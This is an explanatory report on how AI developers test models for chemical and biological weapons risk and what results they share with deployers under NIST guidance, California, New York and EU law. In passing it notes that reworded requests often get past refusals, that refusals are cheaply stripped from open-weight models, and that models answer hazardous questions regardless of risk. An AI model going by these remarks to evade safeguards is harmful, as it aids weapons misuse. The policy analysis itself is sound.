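# Sharing chemical and biological AI evaluation results with the companies that deploy the models

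## What chemical and biological evaluations are, and who depends on their results

A chemical and biological evaluation, or CB evaluation, tests whether an AI model could help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons. Developers, the organisations that first train a model and decide how to release it, run these evaluations before release. They report the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Other organisations then host the model, adapt it or build products on it. Few of these deployers can run the tests themselves, so they rely on what the developer publishes.

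A small company that sells an assistant for biology laboratories might rent access to a developer's model over the internet, add a tool that searches scientific papers and a library of laboratory procedures, and sell the package to universities and drug firms. Before launch, the company needs to know whether the underlying model could bring someone with bad intentions and little training appreciably closer to a weapon. It also needs to know which protections the developer had switched on when testing the model, and whether they also cover requests that arrive through the company's product. Finally, it needs some idea of whether the search tool makes the model better at dangerous work.

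The company can answer almost none of this alone. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Even the organisations that build models may lack the expertise to assess the risk, according to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, draft guidelines published in 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company may not even know which model it is testing. Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer in those fields, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Irish Times article on the industry's preparations against biological misuse. If that arrangement extends to business customers, a laboratory assistant built on Fable would run mostly on Opus.

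### Four kinds of test

The cheapest CB evaluation is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. NIST describes sets of hundreds or thousands of questions, some multiple-choice and some open-ended, over a broad range of topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. Because the questions stay the same, a developer can test every new version of a model on them and compare the scores. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by eliminating the implausible options, so NIST advises question-writers to make the wrong answers tempting and to try some of the questions in open-ended form as a check.

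A recent example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has tested roughly 30 leading models on its 600 chemistry questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private so that they can't appear in a model's training data.

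A score of 67% does not show whether a novice could use the model to make a chemical or biological weapon. A low score is often more informative, because a model that fails at questions easier than the real task probably cannot help much with the real task. Developers sometimes use this reasoning to set a rule-out threshold, a score below which they treat the test as strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. But models have stopped failing these easier tests. NIST noted as early as January 2025 that the best models often matched human experts on tasks simpler than misuse, so those tasks had limited value for many scenarios.

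Assistant tasks come closer to how people use a model. The tester asks for a piece of work, such as a plan or a procedure, and graders with relevant expertise score it against a rubric for accuracy, completeness and feasibility, giving partial credit where appropriate. This identifies models that can state facts but cannot combine them into a plan or procedure. However, the graders see only text, and an expert may approve a procedure that a beginner would get wrong in the lab. NIST suggests checking the grades, where possible, against how people perform when they try to use such answers.

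In an open-ended expert assessment, virologists, molecular biologists or biodefence specialists talk with the model without a fixed list of questions, sometimes posing as an attacker seeking help. They can follow up worrying answers and find problems that no question-writer had thought of. Their conclusions are hard to compare with those of other assessments, because another panel, or the same panel with another week, might have reached different ones. NIST therefore wants evaluators to keep the format and criteria the same from one model to the next.

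The remaining kind, the uplift study, measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting these tests, that such studies are often randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only existing tools such as internet search, then compare the two groups' performance. Some studies set computer-based tasks, others ask participants to plan a whole operation on paper, from first idea to release, and the most demanding have them work in a laboratory.

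NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert assessment as evidence about the real world, but they are easy to do badly. With too few participants, a study that finds no effect cannot rule out a large one. If participants get an afternoon for a task that takes weeks, both groups will fail and the model will look harmless. NIST also recommends looking closely at the best performers as well as the average, because a few people whom the model helps a great deal may be a serious risk even if the typical participant gains little. Participants in laboratory studies should get more than one attempt, since people tend to improve markedly after their first failures.

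No uplift study covers the whole path to a weapon, because it would have to let a participant make a real one. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, explains this in a Financial Times article that The Irish Times republished. Researchers instead use harmless materials of similar technical difficulty, and then have to argue that success with them would carry over to dangerous ones. Even this is slow and expensive. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra calls the available tests snapshots and points out that getting information from a model is one small step for an attacker, who must still obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent.

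### From scores to thresholds

None of these tests gives a yes-or-no answer, so developers write down capability thresholds in advance to help them turn results into decisions. A capability threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before it needs stronger protection. It is based on a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model, how, and which capability they would need. The developer picks tests relevant to that capability, weighs the results to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, and applies the safeguards its policy sets for that outcome.

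Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which it describes in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but did not reach CB-2.

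OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a 2025 product, describes a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The April 2025 edition of the framework reserves Critical for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the full cycle of engineering a biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the card for a life-science model built by further training the general-purpose GPT-5.5, places that model at High, below Critical.

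Both schemes have a lower threshold for amateurs and known weapons and an upper one for experts and new weapons. A deployer should still be wary of treating "below CB-2" and "below Critical" as the same finding, because each company wrote its own definition, chose its own tests and judged its own model. A company's definitions can also change. Anthropic issued four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its thresholds, between February and May 2026, and the last revised the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat model better. Anthropic cards published before and after that revision may use the same label for slightly different things.

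A developer can also put a model above a threshold without having shown that it belongs there. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High while saying that it had no definitive evidence of the capability. This was a sensible precaution given how little the tests can establish, but it means that "High" covers both models that OpenAI has found to be dangerous and models that it could not rule out as dangerous.

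A finding that a model falls below a risk threshold can be just as uncertain. Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It again reported some uncertainty for Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the public evidence, emphasizes how much the decision depended on tests that need a lot of human labour. Outsiders cannot rerun these tests quickly, and companies that deploy the model cannot rerun them at all.

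Developers themselves take shortcuts, including one that NIST calls proxy model comparison. If careful studies have already established how risky model A is, and model B does clearly worse on cheaper related tests, the developer may conclude that B's risk is manageable. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it assessed that Claude Opus 5 did not exceed the chemical and biological risk of Mythos 5, and so gave it the same ASL-3 protections (Anthropic's name for a package of security measures and barriers to misuse) as Opus 4.8. This method saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over to the new one.

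### Safeguards in the model and around it

What a threshold finding means for a product depends on where the safeguards are. A model-level safeguard is part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. A system-level safeguard is outside the model, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous questions before they reach it, a check on who may open an account, or the switch from Fable to Opus 4.8.

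SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested an OpenAI model while OpenAI had its biological content filters disabled, and found the model highly capable on every biology benchmark it ran (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An ordinary OpenAI customer would get less out of the model because the filters would be on, but someone who got past them would have something close to what SecureBio tested. Both facts matter to a deployer, which can work them out only if the evaluator states which safeguards were on. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers who test only with safeguards in place can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful attack on those safeguards.

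Refusal training is a weak defence by itself. NIST observes that models will often comply with a reworded version of a request they had declined. Scale also found on DualChem that models usually answered questions they recognised as having possible harmful uses, and that their willingness to answer did not correspond to the balance of risk and benefit.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The download doesn't include the developer's system-level safeguards. The model does keep its refusals, but Guerra's team at RAND found that removing them was cheap and nearly trivial, on models with capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. If the laboratory-assistant company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, any filter will be one the company has added itself.

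### Who knows what along the supply chain

NIST's draft goes one by one through the organisations between a model's training and its users. Its main advice is for developers, who have the most insight into a model and control how others first get access to it. The table lists the main roles and what an organisation in each role typically knows and controls.

| Role | What it typically knows | What it controls |
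|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's design, training and baseline capabilities; its own unpublished test results | Training, model-level safeguards, the terms of first release |
| Compute provider, such as a cloud company | The security of its own data centres | Physical and digital protection of the model's parameters |
| Model hosting platform | Which models it distributes; signs of misuse on its service | Terms of service, monitoring, removal |
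| Adapter | What further training or data it has added | Changes to the model itself |
| Application developer | Which tools and data the model can reach in the product | Product design and added filters |
| Deployer, in NIST's narrow sense | The setting and purpose of use | Who gets access, and for what |
| Outside evaluator or auditor | Test methods and results across several developers' models | Its own tests and what it concludes from them |
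| Government agency | Threat intelligence, some of it classified | Law enforcement, national-security testing |

NIST also assigns roles to app stores, academic researchers and the public, mostly in spotting and reporting misuse. One firm may hold several roles. The laboratory-assistant company is an application developer and a deployer, and it also becomes an adapter if it trains the model further on its own data. In everyday use "deployer" covers all of these, though EU law gives the word a special meaning.

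The developer knows what the model can do but has little idea who is using the laboratory assistant. The company that sells the assistant knows its customers by name, but it has no independent measure of the model's capabilities. NIST suggests matching access to the hazard. It suggests an identity check where a capability has many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, proof of institutional affiliation as well where the possible harm is serious, and very tight restriction where there is hardly any legitimate use. A company that sells to universities is well placed to make these checks, but it needs the developer to tell it which capabilities require them.

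Small product decisions can also give a system capabilities that the developer's tests didn't cover. In joint pilot studies, the US and UK AI safety institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein sequence tasks once they could run code and use standard bioinformatics software. An application developer who connects such tools changes what the system can do, perhaps by a lot, without changing the model. NIST therefore tells adapters, application developers and deployers to use the developer's information as a starting point and to manage the risks of their own setting.

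### The system card and the NIST draft

Most of that information reaches deployers through the system card. It descends from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document describing a trained model's intended uses and its performance under different conditions and for different groups of people. McCaslin and colleagues call model cards the most widely adopted reporting format. Leading developers now use them to report the results of dangerous-capability tests and cite those results to support claims about a model's risk, a more demanding use than the format had at first. They have no consistent practice on how much detail to give. Readers of even a full card may need to look elsewhere for some results. For example, OpenAI left results for abilities outside biology out of the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card because they were comparable to those of GPT-5.5.

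NIST suggested that the methods behind CB evaluations could be "shared as part of transparency reports or system cards" to promote safety across the supply chain. For a benchmark, that would include how the writers developed and checked the questions; for an expert assessment, the experts' backgrounds and their rubric; and for an uplift study, the sample-size calculations, the time allowed and the choice of participants. Developers could also disclose which tools the model had, how many times they ran each test, and where the results conflicted. NIST listed separately the sensitive findings that may be better shared with a small group. All of these disclosures are voluntary, unlike those that some laws now require. STREAM turns much the same idea into a detailed checklist.

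The US AI Safety Institute, then NIST's AI centre, released the first version of the draft, numbered NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. After more than 70 experts commented, it released a second version on 15 January 2025 with the chemical and biological appendix and a fuller treatment of the supply chain, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Comments closed on 15 March 2025, the last step in the timeline in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, from the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that NIST has finalised, replaced or formally dropped the document, so deployers who cite it are citing a draft.

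The office behind it has since been renamed twice. It dropped the word "safety" in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The office has continued to work on testing. In January 2026 it published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks whose intended readers include deployers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) says the office expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. NIST's consortium of outside organisations also has task groups on chemical and biological security and on templates for documenting AI models and their tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

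## Finding out what the law requires a developer to disclose

Unlike NIST's draft, California law requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their chemical and biological evaluation results when they release a model, and New York law will require much the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union requires a far more detailed report, but developers send it to a regulator and give companies that build on the model more basic documents. None of these laws gives a deployer an express right to the evaluation results themselves.

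### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later training by the developer. A small model trained only on biological data falls outside the law, even if it would be useful to an attacker. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

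Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Giving outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as release. The report must include a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The laboratory-assistant company would learn from this whether its product is a permitted use, but nothing about whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

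Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their own safety frameworks. Catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical or biological weapon, and thereby contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

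The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Many benchmark questions have answers in the scientific literature, so a developer could argue that a high score on them does not amount to a catastrophic risk. That argument is harder to make about a positive result from an uplift study, because the comparison group already had internet search.

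The law does not require any particular test or set minimum content for a summary. A developer may put the required information in a system card, but it does not have to give scores or sample sizes, or say which safeguards were on during testing. A large developer must also publish a framework that describes its risk thresholds, its protections and its use of outside assessors. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The card has to summarise only the assessments that the developer conducted under the framework, so it helps deployers to read the two together.

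SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require new disclosures. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they may have no published criterion. A deployer that accesses a model over the internet could therefore end up using an updated version for which the developer saw no need to publish a new report.

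Some risk information goes only to the state. Large developers send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact a document it publishes under SB 53 where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other state or federal law. The public-safety and national-security grounds cover information hazards, the obvious case in CB work, where spreading a true finding could help an attacker. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

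These rules apply to redactions. A developer that has to publish only a summary can leave out many test details without redacting anything, and it probably does not have to explain those omissions. A system card with no redaction notices may therefore be far from complete.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. This ban is useful to deployers because, on its face, it isn't limited to transparency reports. It should also cover a written answer to a customer who asks which safeguards were on during a biology test.

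However, a customer who receives a misleading answer cannot sue under these rules. Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that there is no private right of action for these breaches, so a deployer would have to rely on its contract or some other law. The attorney general may learn of a breach from an employee, since SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations.

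As of early December 2026, the attorney general does not appear to have announced any case under SB 53.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official state code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, matches California's wording on transparency reports, redactions and false statements almost exactly. A system card that satisfies California's law should therefore meet most of New York's requirements.

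The main differences are in enforcement. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules under it, including additional reporting or publication requirements. This power matters to deployers because the office could use it to require fuller accounts of test results without a new statute. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, but the statute requires it to cover ownership, addresses and contacts, not test results.

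Penalties in New York are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original act allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

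Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A comparison by the accounting firm KPMG lists the state's emergency management agency as the law's administrator.

No federal law appears to impose a comparable duty to publish. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI, including through a December 2025 executive order, and a federal law could preempt SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that propose further rules. California also published recommendations for new safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

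### What the EU requires for companies that build on a model

In EU law a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The universities that buy the laboratory assistant would be deployers. The company that sells it would be a "downstream provider", because it builds a system on someone else's model. Of the two, only the downstream provider has a claim to documents from the model's developer.

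That claim comes from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, describes two sets of documents. Regulators can request the first, which includes the developer's testing process and evaluation results. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties, while trade secrets and confidential business information remain protected.

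The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents of the second set. They include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, how it works with outside software, and the data used to train and test it, but not evaluation results.

The laboratory-assistant company could still argue for some CB information, because Annex XII is only a minimum and a company can hardly understand a biology assistant's capabilities without knowing whether its model has dangerous ones. The developer could answer that lawmakers included evaluation results in the documents for regulators but not in those for companies. That answer is strong against a request for scores and test methods, but weaker against a request for only a plain statement that the model has a hazardous capability and needs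 certain protections.

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, a guide from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Signatories must publish contact details for document requests and answer downstream providers within 14 days unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

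Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Developers outside the Code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. The Act exempts open-source models from both sets of documents unless they pose what it calls systemic risk.

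### The confidential Model Report

The Act places the most advanced general-purpose models in a category called systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code's chapter on these models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four kinds of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The signatory reports the outcome to the European Commission's AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report.

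The Model Report contains much of what a deployer would want to know. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risk, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and what it did to bring out the model's best performance (elicitation). The developer must also compare the scores with human baselines where these apply, and compare the risk from the model when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. It attaches at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators.

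A signatory must give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national-security laws require. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report without delay. A signatory must normally send an update at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office has confidentiality duties over what it receives, so a deployer cannot get a copy just by asking for one.

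The public may get a summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Even then, the developer describes the results and safeguards only at a high level and may remove anything that would weaken its protections or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A deployer could reasonably argue that a summary is necessary whenever other companies must manage CB risk in their own products. The Code's opening principles recognise the value of cooperation with downstream companies, including agreements to share risk information, but do not oblige a developer to sign one.

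These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 through its AI Office, which can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems but not enforcement against model developers.

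The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations, and the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. A request is an early step in an investigation and does not mean the AI Office has found a breach. The Commission has also opened a channel for downstream providers to report suspected violations by the developers they depend on, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

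### Who receives what

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Public information on CB risk | Summaries of large developers' assessments and results | Same as California | A high-level summary, where necessary |
| Extra documents for companies building on the model | None | None | Annex XII documentation, without a duty to include results |
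| Information for the government | Summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Detailed evaluation results for the most advanced models |

The EU documents are for companies that intend to build the model into a system, so a cloud company that only hosts a model may not qualify for them, and a university that only uses the laboratory assistant does not. Anyone can read what the developer publishes under California law. For many European companies, this will be the most informative account of CB results that any law requires a developer to give them. They will get more only if they negotiate for it or the developer volunteers it.

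### Whether transparency duties are enough

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which had provided for third-party audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

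The case for heavier duties is that SB 53 lets developers decide so much, including which thresholds to use and how to word the summary. The ban on false statements does not fix this, because a developer can truthfully report the results of a weak test. In Europe, where the duties are heavier, the worry is about enforcement. Soares reports that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early and argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties.

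Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over concerns that it was too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by CCIA, a technology industry association. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CB testing gives this argument some support, since if a law had fixed a set of benchmark questions in 2024, developers might still be running them long after they had become easy for the best models. SB 53 compels publication and also allows penalties for large developers that break their own frameworks, which gives developers a reason to keep those frameworks vague.

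Developers also object that disclosure exposes their secrets. In December 2025, xAI sued over AB 2013, a separate California law on training data, arguing that it forces companies to reveal proprietary datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*. Competitors would probably learn less from CB results than from training data, so the commercial objection to disclosing CB results is weaker, but the risk of helping an attacker is greater. The EU's Model Report largely avoids both problems because developers give the details to a regulator in confidence. Preparing the report is still a lot of work for developers, and deployers benefit from the details only if the regulator acts on them.

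## Deciding which findings can be published

California's law lets developers redact details for public safety, but it does not list which details are dangerous, so developers have to decide for themselves. The most specific guidance comes from an industry body and NIST. Biologists were arguing over the same problem long before AI developers faced it.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

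The usual term for the problem, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it.

Some of these hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. Others come from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Merely learning that something is possible can make people more likely to succeed in repeating it. Drawing attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data creates an attention hazard, even if the information is already public. There are many ways to do harm, and a published account of what defenders fear most can help an attacker find the most effective ones faster.

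*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples of public concern about biological weapons leading others to pursue them. When the Geneva protocols publicly repudiated biological weapons, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and developed its own. Al-Qaeda began a bioterrorism programme because of US concern about bioterrorism. A system card that identifies the stage of weapons work at which a model helps most could have a similar effect, even if it contains no instructions.

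How hazardous a detail is also depends on who might misuse it. A few sophisticated attackers would probably know the easy findings already or could rediscover them, so publishing those mostly helps defenders. But if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, Lewis and colleagues argue, publishing even an easy finding can be risky, because many of them would never have reached it on their own. The lower capability thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern help for amateurs, so experts already knowing a finding is a weak reason to publish it if it bears on those thresholds.

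### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his Dutch laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. H5N1 did not spread reliably between people, but it killed more than half of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections between 2003 and early 2018. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, also concluded from a different kind of experiment that the virus could become contagious among humans.

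Both groups submitted papers, and a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended against publishing them. The Dutch government tried to use export controls to restrict publication. Researchers paused this type of work while governments, the World Health Organization and professional societies debated what to do. Both papers came out in 2012. The pause mostly ended, and funders adopted new policies for vetting such proposals before funding them.

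Opponents of publication argued that the genetic sequences would make it much easier for someone to create a dangerous strain. Supporters answered that the mutations already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had all of them, and that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. Lewis and colleagues consider these arguments largely unresolved. Keeping the sequences secret could also make a natural pandemic more likely, because the virus would be harder to track.

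The timing made the decision worse, because Fouchier had announced the main result before the board considered the papers, and the dispute then brought it to a far larger audience. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public dispute over whether to release a finding shows attackers which approaches experts consider dangerous. They advise researchers to anticipate hazards before doing the work. That should be easier for AI developers than it was for virologists, because developers choose their test questions and can predict most of the kinds of results those questions might produce.

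### How harmless details combine

Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, which Lewis and colleagues compare to the pieces of a puzzle. A single piece is less hazardous when many of the others remain unknown. The most hazardous piece is the hardest to find, and it may be practical know-how that nobody has written down.

Suppose a system card lists one kind of laboratory problem as a model's strongest subject. A journal article describes the same kind of problem as the one beginners usually fail at. Then a security researcher mentions online that one service offers the model without a filter. Each statement reveals little by itself, but someone who reads all three knows which model to use, what to use it for, and where to find it.

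The developer wrote only the system card, and reviewing that card alone would not have revealed the danger. NIST advises organisations to consider how someone might combine several pieces of information to cause harm. To do this, a reviewer has to read the draft alongside earlier cards, outside evaluators' reports and the scientific literature. The reviewer still cannot foresee what others will publish later.

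### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* in 2025. The document sorts information from biological evaluations by how widely a developer should share it. It does not cover chemistry, so developers have to extend it to chemical tests by analogy.

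The public tier is for information that poses minimal hazard. The trusted-network tier includes government agencies, vetted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and intermediaries. The private tier is for those who have to guard against the model's risks. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create a hazard. The table shows the tiers the Forum assigned, with an asterisk where the right tier may depend on the results.

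| Tier | Information | Reason for the placing | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | Shows what the test covers | Leave out hazardous parts of the threat model |
| Public | Scientific domain | Gives context for the results | The exact sub-field can stay private |
| Public | Broad methods, with one example question for a benchmark | Lets outside experts assess the results | Redact details such as the name of a virus |
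| Public | Methods and results for public benchmarks | Public discussion improves such tests | Report in full |
| Public | Participants' expertise and experience | Helps readers judge a study's validity | Can stay general |
| Public | Models tested* | Lets others interpret or repeat the test | Avoid drawing attention to especially vulnerable models |
| Public | Example tasks* | Makes the results concrete and builds trust | Harmless examples only |
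| Public | Method of analysis* | Lets readers check the numbers | Details of misuse-relevant capabilities go to trusted networks |
| Public | Main findings, including human baselines and overall risk levels* | Supports trust in safety claims | Hold back exploitable weaknesses |
| Public | Limitations | Prevents misreading | None given |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models* | Experts need them for technical discussion | Keep the most severe mostly private |
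| Trusted networks | Detailed methods | May involve hazardous or proprietary material | Public benchmarks are an exception |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis of results* | Lets experts improve the tests | Some of it can be public in outline |
| Trusted networks | Elicitation methods* | Explain the scores but could help attackers | Effort and general approach can be public |
| Private | Specific weaknesses in a model* | Attackers could exploit them | Share more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months |
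| Private | Specific data used to improve biology scores | Misuse and commercial concerns | A developer can state publicly what it excluded |
| Private | Private test datasets | Only people who need them for a decision should see them | Trusted networks may sometimes see them |

The experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods. Many wanted them to, because a low score after an afternoon of casual prompting is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score after weeks of specialist work. However, a full description of what worked could also help an attacker get more out of the model. The experts did not agree enough to support publishing the methods, so the Forum suggests that developers instead publish general principles, such as letting the model use tools, and the number of hours they spent.

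It is unclear where companies that deploy models fit in this scheme. The Forum does not list them as members of trusted networks, though some might qualify as key vendors. It does name deployers among those who may need to know about a specific weakness. The company selling the laboratory assistant therefore has a stronger claim to be told about a weakness in a filter it relies on than to see a detailed analysis of the test results.

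### How NIST's lists compare

NIST drew up its lists for the risk assessment that guides testing, and it recommends deciding case by case what to publish, consulting US agencies if necessary. The information it considers useful to publish is mostly about how a developer works. It includes the general framework for building threat scenarios, broad categories of attacker, the aspects of capability considered, the factors used to rank scenarios, the approach to estimating risk, and how the developer recruits and organises expert panels.

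The information that NIST says may need a smaller audience is mostly findings. It includes detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm, details of how someone could acquire an agent or carry out each step of an attack, and information about specific pathogens. This fits the Forum's view that overall risk levels can be public but full threat models should not be.

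NIST and the Frontier Model Forum differ over how much to publish about uplift studies. NIST suggests that developers could describe the design of these studies in their system cards. The Frontier Model Forum would publish participants' expertise and the study's limitations, but keep the detailed methods private or share them only within trusted networks. NIST's position seems better, because a deployer needs to know whether participants had an afternoon or a month, and publishing that would not help anyone make a weapon.

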